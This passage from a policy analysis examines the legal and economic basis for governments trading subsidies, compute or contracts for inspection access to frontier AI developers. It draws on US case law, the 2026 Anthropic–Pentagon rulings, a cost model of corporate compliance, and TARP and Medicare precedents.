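The US government can usually make inspection a condition of support if the inspectors look at what it paid for. Courts have long accepted that a firm may waive its right to refuse inspection in return for federal business, but they become more sceptical as the inspection moves away from the funded project. They also disagree about how hard an agency may press a firm that refuses its terms, as two 2026 rulings on Anthropic showed.

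### Consent in place of a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of offices and factories as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a workplace-safety inspector needs a warrant if the owner refuses entry. Such a warrant is fairly easy to get, because officials need only show that they picked the business under a neutral plan. Inspectors don't need a warrant in a few industries with a long history of close regulation, such as mining, but AI development has no such history. They also don't need one if the business consents to the inspection.

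The closest case on consent by contract is *Zap v. United States* (1946). Zap, an engineer, did experimental work on aircraft wings for the Navy under a contract that kept his accounts "open at all times" to the government. He paid a test pilot about $2,500 but wrote the cheque for $4,000 and billed the Navy for that amount. FBI agents working under Navy officials inspected his books at his office for several weeks, and his bookkeeper gave them the cheque. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Zap had waived any claim to privacy in business documents related to the contracts when he agreed to inspection to win the work. The three dissenters also thought the inspection lawful and objected only to the agents keeping the cheque.

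In 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court vacated the judgment in *Zap* and ordered the lower court to dismiss the indictment. The order cited only *Ballard v. United States*, a case about excluding women from juries, an issue unrelated to the search. The reasoning in *Zap* is therefore not binding, but the Court never rejected it and later courts have continued to cite it.

*Zap* is also narrower than it looks. A statute gave the government the same right to inspect, so the Court did not have to rely on the contract alone. The agents came during business hours and used no force. Zap protested when he returned from a trip, but his staff kept helping them, so the Court did not decide what happens when a firm refuses entry. If a firm did refuse, a careful agency would ask a judge to enforce the contract, as Intel's agreement allowed.

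In *Wyman v. James* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court held that New York could require families on welfare to let a caseworker visit their homes, and could end the benefits of a mother who refused. The Court did not consider the visit a search, and found it reasonable even if it was one. It reasoned in part that the mother had a choice, since she would lose only the benefits by refusing. Three justices dissented.

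*Wyman* would help a government that only stops paying a developer who refuses inspectors. It gives less support to inspections by someone who might report a crime, because the Court stressed that the caseworker was there to help the child. Lower courts have also not treated every signature as consent. In 2014 a federal appeals court struck down a Florida law that required all applicants for cash welfare to take a drug test, although the applicants had signed consent forms. In 1992 another federal appeals court held that a hospital's promise of access, given in return for federal health money, was consent only to reasonable searches, and it ruled against investigators who had no neutral plan for choosing which hospitals to examine.

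An AI funding agreement could easily meet that objection by stating how often inspectors may come and what would trigger an extra visit, so that a developer could not claim that officials had singled it out.

### Conditions that reach outside the programme

A recipient who freely agrees to a condition is sometimes not bound by it. Under the doctrine of "unconstitutional conditions", the government may not deny someone a benefit on grounds that infringe a constitutional right, even if that person had no right to the benefit.

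The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2013). Congress had funded private groups fighting HIV/AIDS abroad on two conditions. They could not use the money to promote the legalisation of prostitution, and they had to have a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Several groups challenged the second condition because they wanted to stay neutral and feared losing the trust of the prostitutes they worked with. The Court struck it down by six votes to two.

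Chief Justice Roberts's opinion starts from the ordinary rule that anyone who dislikes a funding condition can decline the money. Congress may specify which activities it wants to subsidise, but it may not use the money to regulate speech outside the programme. A group can support a cause with its own money while keeping federal funds out of it, but it can't declare a belief when spending federal funds and deny it the rest of the time. Roberts conceded that the line is "hardly clear", because a legislature can always define its programme to include the condition, but he added that Congress cannot escape the First Amendment that way.

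Inspection doesn't force anyone to profess a belief, so the case doesn't apply directly. A requirement to hand over dated test reports would be much easier to defend than a requirement to endorse the government's AI policy, which would probably fail. But a developer's lawyers would still use the case's distinction to argue that inspecting a data centre the government helped to build enforces the terms of the subsidy, while inspecting everything else the company owns uses the subsidy as leverage.

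The government's best reply is *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). Congress had told universities to give military recruiters the same access as other employers or lose federal funds, and a whole university could lose its funds because its law school refused. The Court unanimously upheld the law, reasoning that a funding condition cannot be unconstitutional if Congress could have imposed the same duty directly.

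Congress could probably require frontier developers to admit inspectors, provided the law used neutral criteria to choose whom to inspect and required a warrant when a developer objected. A funding condition with the same safeguards would require little more than Congress could order directly. A condition that let officials into any building at any hour would go far beyond that, and a developer would have a decent chance of defeating it in court.

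### Who may write the condition

The body that writes a condition largely determines how hard it will be to remove.

| Source of the duty | How the government adds it | How the government removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress passes a law | Congress passes another law |
| Regulation | An agency publishes a rule, often without public comment if it concerns grants | The agency publishes a new rule |
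| Executive order | The president signs it | The same president or a later one revokes it |
| Contract term | An agency negotiates it with the firm | The two sides sign an amendment, or the agency waives it |

The CHIPS Act lets the Commerce Secretary make agreements on terms the Secretary "considers appropriate". That is ample authority for inspecting a subsidised factory, since the government has to know whether the firm built it. It would be a much weaker basis for checking how an AI developer tests for biological weapons risks, because Congress was paying for chip production. Since 2024, federal judges have interpreted statutes without deferring to the agency's reading. They respect a wide grant of discretion, but the agency must still explain how a condition serves the programme.

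Courts have enforced that limit against other agencies. In September 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island threw out a requirement that states help with immigration enforcement to receive emergency-management grants. States have some constitutional protections against funding conditions that companies do not, so a developer could not reuse the states' whole argument. It could still use the part about arbitrary decisions, since an agency may not impose unrelated terms on anyone.

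An agency that leases out its own land is in a simpler position, because a landlord normally decides who may enter and on what terms. The Energy Department can reserve a right to enter its own site without relying on a theory about AI safety.

A duty written into a statute is the hardest to bargain away, which is why Intel's ban on expanding in China lasted longer than its inspection duties. But Congress can't easily make an agency use its powers, and courts rarely order an agency to start enforcing a rule. A statutory inspection duty could therefore stay in force for years without any inspections taking place.

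### When the government cuts off the money

In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled large numbers of research and education grants, and the resulting lawsuits help show what a firm that refuses inspection could expect. In April, in *Department of Education v. California*, the Supreme Court indicated that recipients who want payment under a cancelled grant should sue in the Court of Federal Claims. In August it applied the same view to health research grants. The claims court can award money but generally can't order an agency to restart a grant.

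This rule gives a government leverage. If a developer refuses inspectors and the agency stops paying, the developer may wait years for a judgment while its building site stands idle. But the rule also protects a government that cancels an award for a bad reason, so a developer has to plan for losing the money even if it admits every inspector.

Judges have been stricter when a cutoff punishes speech. In April 2025 the administration demanded, among many other things, that Harvard hire an outside auditor to check its students and staff for "viewpoint diversity". Harvard refused, and the government froze more than $2 billion in research grants. Judge Allison Burroughs ruled in September 2025 that the government had retaliated against protected speech and skipped the steps that civil-rights law requires before a cutoff. The government appealed.

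The demands Harvard refused included an audit, so the case is a warning to anyone drafting an inspection clause. Checking when a developer ran its safety tests is very different from checking its employees' opinions. But if inspectors examined how it trained its model to answer political questions, the developer could plausibly claim that officials were using the inspection to police its views.

### How hard an agency may press

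The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best recent evidence of what the government may do to an AI developer that refuses a contract term, although it concerned the uses of a model, not inspection. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with it. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, so the litigation split between two courts.

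On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*). She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its AI supplier. But she found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, had not given the company proper notice, and had no statutory basis for its order to contractors. The government's lawyers conceded the last point. Lin distinguished contractual power, such as declining to renew a contract, from the sovereign power the government used when it banned Anthropic from every agency and tried to cut it off from private customers.

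A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled the opposite way, two to one, on the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Act lets an agency exclude a supplier if the agency's head finds in writing that this is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. It covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its use. The majority saw no need for a bad motive, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by the technology trade association CCIA. The statute in the California case refers to an "adversary" who may sabotage a system. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading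 of that narrower definition.

The two courts disagreed about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit's First Amendment passage, reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), relies on the fact that the Pentagon included Anthropic in a $200 million contract award in 2025, despite the company's years of campaigning for AI safety, and acted only when the company rejected the term. Lin pointed out that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without trouble, that the private talks had stayed polite, and that the punishment came one day after a public statement.

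The timeline can't settle this, because Anthropic's final refusal and its public criticism came in the same statement. Lin's view is more convincing for the orders that went beyond the Pentagon's own purchases, since the Pentagon could avoid an unwanted contract term without banning the supplier from unrelated agencies. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion, which is easier to explain as a decision about what to buy.

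The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a group that favours limited government, argued in a brief supporting Anthropic that the Pentagon was imposing an unconstitutional condition, but the majority treated the case as a contract dispute. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

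The legally safe course under both rulings is to make support conditional on inspection access and withhold it from a firm that refuses. Telling the firm's private customers to stop doing business with it would be unlawful under Lin's reasoning, and the government has not defended that power. It is less clear whether an agency could label a developer a supply-chain risk for refusing inspectors. Refusing to open records doesn't manipulate a product, but an agency could argue that it can't rule out manipulation without seeing them.

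Judge Henderson, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. That pressure would also cast doubt on consent to inspection. The *Zap* reasoning depended on a contractor who had volunteered for inspection to get business. A company that agreed to inspection to avoid being labeled a security threat could later argue that it never really consented, although a large firm with good lawyers would find that hard to prove.

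### Three inspections

Suppose the government guarantees a developer's loan for a new data centre, and the contract lets inspectors enter on reasonable notice, count the chips and read the compute logs. This is almost certainly lawful, because the inspection concerns the funded project and the developer could have borrowed without the guarantee.

If the borrower rents the computers to someone else, its own consent may not be enough. In *Chapman v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court held that a landlord could not consent to a search of a tenant's house. By analogy, a cloud company that signed the agreement could admit inspectors to its data halls and show them its own billing records, but it probably could not consent to a search of a tenant's files. The contract should therefore require the borrower to get written consent from any developer that trains models there. Similarly, a company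 can promise to make its engineers available for interviews, but it can't waive their personal right not to incriminate themselves.

If the inspectors also want to visit a laboratory that the developer paid for itself, the agency would have to name the laboratory in the agreement and explain why access to it matters, because the waiver in *Zap* covered documents related to the government contracts. A good reason would be that the laboratory trains or tests the models that will run in the subsidised building. Biden's revoked order on federal land used a link of this kind for its model tests. An agency could also cite *FAIR*, where Congress put a whole university's funding at risk over access to one school, but Congress had written that condition itself. An agency relying only on its power to set appropriate terms would be in a much weaker position, and would do better to limit itself to records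 and tests of the models concerned.

A laboratory abroad may have less protection. In its second ruling on the HIV/AIDS programme, in 2020, the US Supreme Court held that the government could impose the prostitution policy on the American groups' foreign affiliates, because foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. If a developer ran its Gulf data centre through a separate foreign company, that company probably could not invoke the Fourth Amendment. Local law would still apply, and the host government could refuse to let American inspectors in.

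A funding contract could also require a developer to admit foreign or international inspectors on American soil, since a firm may invite anyone it likes. British officials have already tested American models by agreement. The contract would have to name these inspectors, because the clause in *Zap* extended only to representatives of the US government. Admitting them might also require an export licence, as American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export. The funding agency should itself decide whether the developer has broken the agreement, since courts are wary of agencies that hand their decisions to outsiders without permission from Congress.

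Congress has rejected a similar arrangement before. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets international inspectors visit private chemical plants in the United States. The 1998 law that carries it out provides for a warrant if a company withholds consent, and it prohibits the government from making anyone waive a constitutional right, for any purpose related to the treaty, as a condition of a federal contract or benefit. That ban covers only chemical weapons, so it would not stop an AI agreement. But it shows that legislators have seen consent to foreign inspections in exchange for government benefits as a threat to companies' rights, and Congress could easily add the same clause to a law carrying out a future AI treaty.

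### The European Union and Britain

EU state aid law mainly governs whether a government may subsidise a firm at all. A member state must normally notify the European Commission of planned aid and wait for approval. The Commission can attach conditions, and it can order the state to recover unlawful aid up to ten years after it was granted. Unlike the CHIPS guardrails, the EU's procedural regulation includes a right of entry. If the Commission seriously doubts that a recipient is complying with its decision on an individual award, its officials may visit the firm's premises, ask for explanations and copy records.

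Those visits check compliance with the aid decision, and the Commission approves aid largely on competition grounds. They would cover a developer's safety tests only if the decision mentioned those tests. A member state could put wider inspection terms into its own grant agreement, as long as the terms did not breach other EU law, for instance by favouring domestic firms.

Britain replaced the EU system with the Subsidy Control Act 2022. Public authorities assess most of their own subsidies against a list of principles, including that a subsidy be proportionate to its policy objective. Competitors can challenge a decision in the Competition Appeal Tribunal, usually within a month. Inspection terms should meet these principles easily, since they make a subsidy less generous. The Act also lets an authority recover money that a firm spends on something other than the subsidy's purpose. A developer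 that built the promised data centre but refused to admit inspectors would not have misspent the money, so a British funder would have to write both the duty to admit them and the duty to repay into the agreement.

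## How much does public money matter to a frontier developer, and when does refusal pay?

The law leaves governments fairly free to offer subsidies and compute in exchange for verification access, but a developer has to want what they offer. The largest AI companies now spend so much that most public programmes are tiny by comparison. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft put more than $210 billion into capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year.

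At the third quarter's pace, the four companies together spend about $2.3 billion a day. In less than three weeks, they would spend as much as the entire CHIPS grant budget.

| Public money | Amount | Time the four companies take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act grants, whole programme | $39 billion | 17 days |
| Intel's CHIPS award | $7.9 billion | 3½ days |
| South Korea's planned frontier programme | $3.5 billion | 1½ days |
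| IndiaAI Mission | $1.25 billion | 13 hours |
| US National AI Research Resource, operations centre for five years | $35 million | 22 minutes |

The comparison exaggerates the gap a little, because the companies' figure covers all their capital projects, including Amazon's warehouses and the servers that ordinary cloud customers use. But even if only a third of that spending went to AI, the CHIPS budget would cover less than two months of the four companies' AI spending.

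OpenAI and Anthropic have no search engine or online shop to pay for their computers, so they depend on investors. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round in March 2026, about three times the CHIPS grant budget (吕 2026, *OpenAI抢跑融资、Anthropic账单压顶*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

### Who needs the help

A university laboratory or a small company may have no way to get enough chips except through public compute. Motif, a Korean start-up, could not have paid for six months of the chips it got from the state with its last funding round. Chip makers have more choice, but their factories are so expensive that a grant and a tax credit can decide where they build.

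Governments can most easily buy verification access from the developers they have least reason to inspect. National champions are a partial exception, because a government that funds one heavily enough might end up with a frontier developer that still depends on public money.

It is harder to say how much public money matters to OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic has promised to buy more than $600 billion of computing, about nine years of revenue at its third-quarter pace, though that revenue is growing quickly. 吕 reports that funds linked to the investment firm Blackstone plan to lend $9 billion towards Anthropic's purchase of Google's chips, at a yield above 10%. If a federal guarantee cut the rate on that debt to 5%, Anthropic would save $450 million a year, a lot of money even for a company of its size.

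Investors have also become choosier. In October 2026 OpenAI was seeking about $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion. By early November it had reportedly raised $11 billion at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). At the start of December it extended a $20 billion round at the same valuation (Pritchard, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*, citing the Financial Times). OpenAI is not poor, but if private money became scarce, a public guarantee could matter more to either company than any grant does now.

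### What the large developers still ask for

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), sent the White House's science office a letter listing what the company wanted from the government. The letter is mostly about electricity. Lehane wanted the United States to add 100 gigawatts of power capacity a year, noting that it added 51 in 2024 while China added 429. He also asked for quicker environmental reviews, especially on federal land, and faster connections to the grid.

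Lehane's most expensive request was for Congress to extend the 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and AI data centres. OpenAI's six announced sites represented over $400 billion of investment in three years. If all of it had qualified, which is unlikely, the credit would have been worth $140 billion, more than three times the CHIPS grant budget. OpenAI's partners would have received part of that, since they pay for much of the building.

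A credit on that scale is one of the few benefits that even Google would find hard to turn down. As with the permits in IFP's plan, no company would fall behind its rivals by accepting inspection to get it. The Bloomberg Government column *OpenAI's Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* argued that Congress should tie any such support to "clear and measurable public benefit requirements". Consent to inspection could easily be one of them. Congress does not appear to have widened the credit, so it can still offer to do so.

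Developers also want the government as a customer. In May, Lehane (2026) asked congressional leaders to fund "strategic compute", a reserve of chips and data centres on which the government could run frontier models for national security. He cited a report that the White House had approved $9 billion for AI at the spy agencies. OpenAI would presumably sell the government the models to run on those machines. Officials would then have a contract they could withhold, but the agencies would also depend on OpenAI.

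About five weeks later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, floated the idea that leading AI companies should each give the US government 5% of their shares, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. At OpenAI's November valuation, that stake would be worth about $62 billion. A company willing to give away that much does not need a $500 million grant. As Intel's case showed, though, shares give the government no right to information unless it negotiates one.

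### The "backstop" dispute

The argument over guarantees began on 5 November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could "backstop" the financing of AI infrastructure, covering lenders' losses if borrowers failed. When an interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered "Exactly", according to Gizmodo. Within hours she wrote that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point".

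Altman went further the next day, writing, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers," according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. ITPro quoted him as saying that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that others would replace any that failed.

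Senator Elizabeth Warren was unconvinced, and in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025) she wrote that OpenAI might be entangling itself with the government and the economy so that the state would have to rescue it. She also wrote that OpenAI's October letter had sought loan guarantees or grants that could prop up its commercial data centres. That overstates OpenAI's request, which was for loan guarantees and grants to help manufacturers of things like transformers and steel. But the tax credit would have gone directly to data centres, so Altman's denial did not cover everything his company had asked for.

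The dispute matters for inspection because a guarantee gives the government leverage only if it could tolerate the company's failure. If five companies are interchangeable, as Sacks's remark suggests, officials can refuse one of them support without much harm to the country. But a company too important to fail could turn inspectors away and still expect a rescue.

A developer that needed a rescue would also agree to almost anything. *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026) reports that in October 2026 two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, proposed a nonbinding resolution that failing AI companies should go through bankruptcy instead. Their case against bailouts is reasonable, but in avoiding the cost, Congress would also give up its strongest bargaining position.

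### Faster permits for everyone

Blum (2026) wrote in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* that power is the biggest obstacle to getting AI data centres running. Faster permits may therefore be worth more to a developer than cash. Congress gave them to the whole industry in the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which the House passed by 249 votes to 176 and the president signed on 3 December 2026, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026).

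The Act sets tighter deadlines for environmental reviews, which often take five years or more, and generally gives opponents 150 days to challenge an approval in court. Projects with limited federal involvement skip the review altogether (MPR News, *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews*, 2026). In return, lawmakers sought to make data centres pay for their own power, but none of the Act's widely reported terms requires developers to admit inspectors.

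This weakens the bargain in three ways. Federal land becomes somewhat less attractive because private sites will also get through review sooner. An agency that adds an inspection clause may have to show that its involvement remains "limited". Blum notes that the Act makes it harder for an administration to withdraw a permit, so officials would struggle to use withdrawal as a threat.

Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, called the law a "covert bailout", meaning help through looser rules instead of payments. They grouped it with the securities regulator's decision to relax its rules for some data-centre bonds. "Bailout" seems too strong for a permitting law that also covers wind farms and gas pipelines. They are right that rule changes can be worth a great deal to a company, but a government can't withdraw a general rule change from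 one developer that refuses inspection.

### When a firm keeps its word

A firm weighing a subsidy counts the cost of access only for the years it intends to comply. A company that already plans to turn inspectors away in year four will therefore accept a smaller subsidy than one that plans to comply for the full term, so signing quickly is not evidence of good faith.

After signing, the firm faces a new choice each year. It does better to comply at time *t* only while

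q × K(t) + B(t) > V(t)

Here *q* is the firm's estimate of the chance that the government enforces the contract, and *K* is the sum the government could recover if it does. *B* is the value of the future benefits the firm would lose by refusing, and *V* is what it would gain by refusing.

This example uses the same invented $500 million grant, with ten years of inspections that cost the firm $20 million a year, but the clawback now shrinks by a tenth of its original amount with each year of compliance. After year four, $300 million remains recoverable. If the firm puts the chance of enforcement at one half, its expected loss from refusing is $150 million. The firm has already received the whole grant, so *B* is zero.

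If inspection costs the firm nothing but staff time, refusing would save it $120 million over the remaining six years. Complying is still cheaper in every year, because each remaining year adds $25 million to the expected repayment and only $20 million to the saving. That would change only if the chance of enforcement fell below 40%.

The calculation changes when inspection would delay a major release. OpenAI's annualised revenue is about $50 billion (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*), or $137 million a day. Suppose, as a guess, that each day's delay to an important model costs a company of that size a tenth of its daily revenue, as customers wait or try a rival. A 30-day delay would then cost about $411 million, so the firm would refuse the inspectors and risk losing the $150 million.

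The delay would cost the company profit, which is smaller than the lost revenue. If serving the lost customers would have used up half the revenue, the delay costs about $205 million, and refusal still pays. A delay costs nothing if the model was not ready for release anyway, so an inspection that runs alongside the company's own testing costs the company much less than one that starts afterward.

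### Changing the terms

The form of the support matters more than its size. The table shows how long a delay each arrangement would outweigh at the end of year four, again at $13.7 million a day and with even odds of enforcement. The even odds don't apply to computing time. The funder only has to stop providing it, so the firm expects to lose all of it.

| What the firm could lose | Expected loss from refusing | Delay at which refusing starts to pay |
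|---|---|---|
| A $500 million grant, with a clawback that shrinks over ten years | $150 million | 11 days |
| The same grant, recoverable in full for ten years | $250 million | 18 days |
| Computing time worth $50 million a year, with six years to run | $300 million | 22 days |
| A 35% tax credit on a $10 billion data centre, recoverable in full | $1.75 billion | 128 days |

The ranking of the penalties changes near the end of the contract. After year nine, the firm has only one more year of computing time to lose, which is worth less than four days of delay, and the shrinking clawback is worth less than two. The full clawback is still worth more than 18 days of delay, but it drops to zero the day after year ten, so the firm has a strong reason to postpone anything awkward until then. The threat of losing computing time stays effective for longer if the arrangement has no end date and the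 firm expects to want more.

The last row covers the benefit that OpenAI requested. If Congress applied the chip credit's recapture rule to data centres and made inspection a condition, a developer could lose $3.5 billion on a single building. Even if the firm thought the tax authorities had a one in four chance of collecting, it would accept up to two months' delay rather than refuse inspection.

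A court order affects the other side of the inequality by reducing what the firm gains from refusing. Suppose the government can ask a judge to compel access, and the firm thinks this has a 70% chance of succeeding before the release. Refusal then has only a 30% chance of avoiding the $411 million delay, so it is worth about $123 million, and the shrinking clawback of $150 million is enough to deter it. If the firm puts the government's chance below about 64%, the clawback is too small. The court would therefore have to act quickly, and the 180-day wait in Intel's contract would be far too long.

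Even a clawback that never shrinks can lose nearly all its force as the developer grows. By 吕's figures, Anthropic's revenue was $1.1 billion in the first half of 2025 and $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. On the same assumption about delay, an expected loss of $150 million would have outweighed about eight months of delay to Anthropic in early 2025, but only about eight days by the summer of 2026.

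A grant can still be useful. To outweigh a 30-day delay for a company with OpenAI's revenue, the government would need to be able to recover about $820 million in year four. If the clawback shrinks over time, that requires an original grant of about $1.4 billion, less than a fifth of what Intel received. But a developer that expected a 30-day delay every year would lose over $4 billion in ten years and would refuse the grant. A funder would probably gain more by speeding up inspections than by increasing the grant.

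### What the arithmetic leaves out

The chance of enforcement is the weakest number in the model. One half is generous for a government that is not publicly known to have recovered any money under the CHIPS guardrails and that released Intel from its inspection duties while most of the grant was still unpaid. At one in ten, the expected loss from refusing in year four drops to $30 million, equivalent to about two days of delay. The chance also changes with elections, and a firm that dislikes an administration may wait for the next one.

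An agency that runs its work on a developer's models would harm itself by cutting the developer off, so "strategic compute" could give the government something to withhold but make it less willing to do so. Officials can also punish a refusal in ways no contract mentions, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. Fear of such punishment may keep a firm compliant even when refusing would make financial sense. But a government that relies on this fear is using threats, and courts have disagreed about how far it may go.

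A developer's concern for its reputation mostly helps the funder. Breaking a public promise to admit inspectors may worry customers, employees and the investors the developer will soon need. This matters more for a company about to go public, because it may have to disclose the dispute. The effect is weaker if the developer can say that the inspectors endangered its secrets, a claim outsiders will find hard to judge.

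Other funders complicate *B*, because a firm that loses public support loses only what it can't replace. 吕 reports that funds from the United Arab Emirates discussed putting up to $10 billion into OpenAI. A developer with that kind of alternative would hardly miss a $50 million allocation of computing time. Funders could counter this by agreeing to treat a breach of one contract as a breach of all, as lenders often do, but governments would have to be willing to act together.

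The model also treats *V* as a business cost, but *V* depends on what the inspectors would find. A firm that skipped its biological-weapons tests gains much more by refusing than a firm with nothing to hide, which gains only a little time, so refusals should be most common where inspection matters most. Still, if a developer risks $300 million to keep inspectors away from one model, officials have a good reason to investigate that model more closely by other means.

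Most firms would never refuse outright, though. They would send the logs three weeks late, offer four days of testing instead of twenty, or make the engineer who ran the tests unavailable until after the release. Each tactic gives the firm much of the benefit of refusing, but none is clearly a serious enough breach to justify taking back hundreds of millions of dollars.

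## What happened elsewhere when recipients could do without the money?

Recipients in other fields have also had to weigh public support against its conditions. Large American banks took government capital in 2008 and returned most of it within 14 months. Hospitals have accepted inspection in return for Medicare payments since the 1960s, and universities that want federal grants have followed safety rules for genetic research since 1976. India kept admitting inspectors to a nuclear power station after the United States stopped supplying fuel for it.

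### The banks that repaid early

In October 2008 the US Treasury began buying shares in banks under the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). Its main scheme for banks put $204.9 billion into 707 institutions, according to *Exiting TARP* (2011), an audit by the programme's special inspector general (SIGTARP). About 80% of that went to 17 large banks.

The money was cheap. Most banks paid the Treasury a 5% annual dividend for the first five years and 9% after that. A month before the scheme began, Goldman Sachs had agreed to pay Warren Buffett's company 10% on similar shares.

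Congress tightened the conditions in February 2009, after the largest banks had signed, by ordering new limits on bonuses. At banks that had received more than $500 million, U.S. Treasury rules capped bonuses at a third of pay for the five senior executives and the 20 best-paid employees. The Treasury's *Executive Compensation Program Overview* explains that the limits lasted only while a bank had obligations to the government.

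The Treasury also had a modest form of verification access. The standard contract let it examine a bank's books and question its senior officers, working through the bank's regulator. That right ended once the Treasury held less than a tenth of its original investment, so a bank could end it by repaying.

At first the banks could not repay for three years unless they raised enough private capital. The February law abolished the waiting period and also gave the banks a new reason to leave.

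Nine of the largest banks returned $66.7 billion on 17 June 2009, less than eight months after the first payments. In December Bank of America repaid $45 billion, Wells Fargo $25 billion and Citigroup $20 billion. The Treasury had converted another $25 billion of its Citigroup investment into ordinary shares, so it remained a shareholder until it finished selling them a year later.

Bank of America pushed hard to leave. Regulators had told it to raise $22.5 billion by selling new shares before it repaid. Between 4 November and 1 December it sent them 11 proposals, all of which fell short, but they accepted the last one and the bank raised $19.3 billion. Its executives told SIGTARP that escaping the pay rules was one of many reasons for leaving. They also worried about how the market saw a bank that still depended on the government, and the bank was looking for a new chief executive. Citigroup's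 chief executive confirmed that the pay limits were a factor there too.

The regulators relaxed their criteria within weeks of setting them, and the Treasury urged Wells Fargo to repay faster. Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner wanted the banks to raise private capital early, a reasonable aim in a financial crisis. But this meant that the funder and the recipients both wanted the arrangement to end, much as Commerce and Intel did in 2025.

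### How much of it was about pay?

Wilson and Wu (2012), in *Escaping TARP*, studied which banks left the programme in 2009. Banks that had paid their chief executives highly in 2008 were significantly more likely to leave early, as were larger banks and those with better profits, stronger capital and fewer bad loans. Banks that raised private capital in 2009 were also more likely to leave.

This fits the view that executives left the program to protect their bonuses, but it doesn't prove it, because a strong bank can both pay its chief executive more and repay more easily. The interviews with executives make the pay explanation more convincing, though executives who had several reasons to leave may not know which mattered most.

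*Executive pay limits narrowed scope of TARP banking rescue* (2012), a Boston College summary of a study by Carter, Cadman and Lynch, reports that 35 of 263 publicly traded banks approved for government money declined it. Refusal was linked to higher pay for the chief executive. The banks that declined went on to lend as much as those that accepted, and were just as strong financially. The researchers saw a benefit in this, concluding that the pay rules may have kept away banks that didn't need help. The same result would be a problem for a government offering money in exchange for inspection, because it mostly wants to inspect the strong firms.

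The weaker banks that stayed behaved very differently. If a bank missed six quarterly dividends, the Treasury could appoint up to two directors to its board. *The Carrot and the Stick* (Mücke, Pelizzon and colleagues, 2021) found that banks worked hard to avoid this. At banks that had missed one, two or three payments, the number of missed payments rose by an average of nearly 0.8 in the next quarter. At banks that had missed five, it rose by only 0.42. After the sixth missed payment, when the Treasury could already appoint directors, the figure went back up to 0.77.

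The Treasury appointed directors at only 16 of the 162 banks where it gained the right to do so. The threat still worked because bank managers did not want government directors and knew exactly when the Treasury could appoint them. This suggests a funder doesn't need to punish every breach if the recipient still depends on its money.

The strong banks also kept much of what they had gained. Berger and Roman (2013) found that the programme increased the market share and market power of the banks it helped, mainly or entirely those that repaid early. A bank could use the government's capital to survive the panic, then repay it with interest and be free of the conditions while its competitors were still recovering.

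Frontier developers resemble the strong banks in some ways. They can raise private money, and they compete for the same few employees, so they would dislike any condition that made recruitment harder. But inspection would not cut executives' pay, so executives would have less personal motive to leave the program. The banks were also paying dividends on the capital they received, so they had more reason to repay it than a developer would have to return a construction grant it had already spent.

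The biggest difference is that banking law required federal examiners to inspect banks before the rescue and still does. If a developer left an inspection agreement, the government might have no other right to inspect it.

### Why hospitals stay in Medicare

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and some disabled people, pays for about a quarter of hospital care in the United States. To receive its payments, a hospital must meet safety standards called conditions of participation and let inspectors check that it does. A hospital with an income of $400 million a year might lose $100 million a year by refusing.

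In the compliance model, these future payments are a large *B* that doesn't shrink from year to year.

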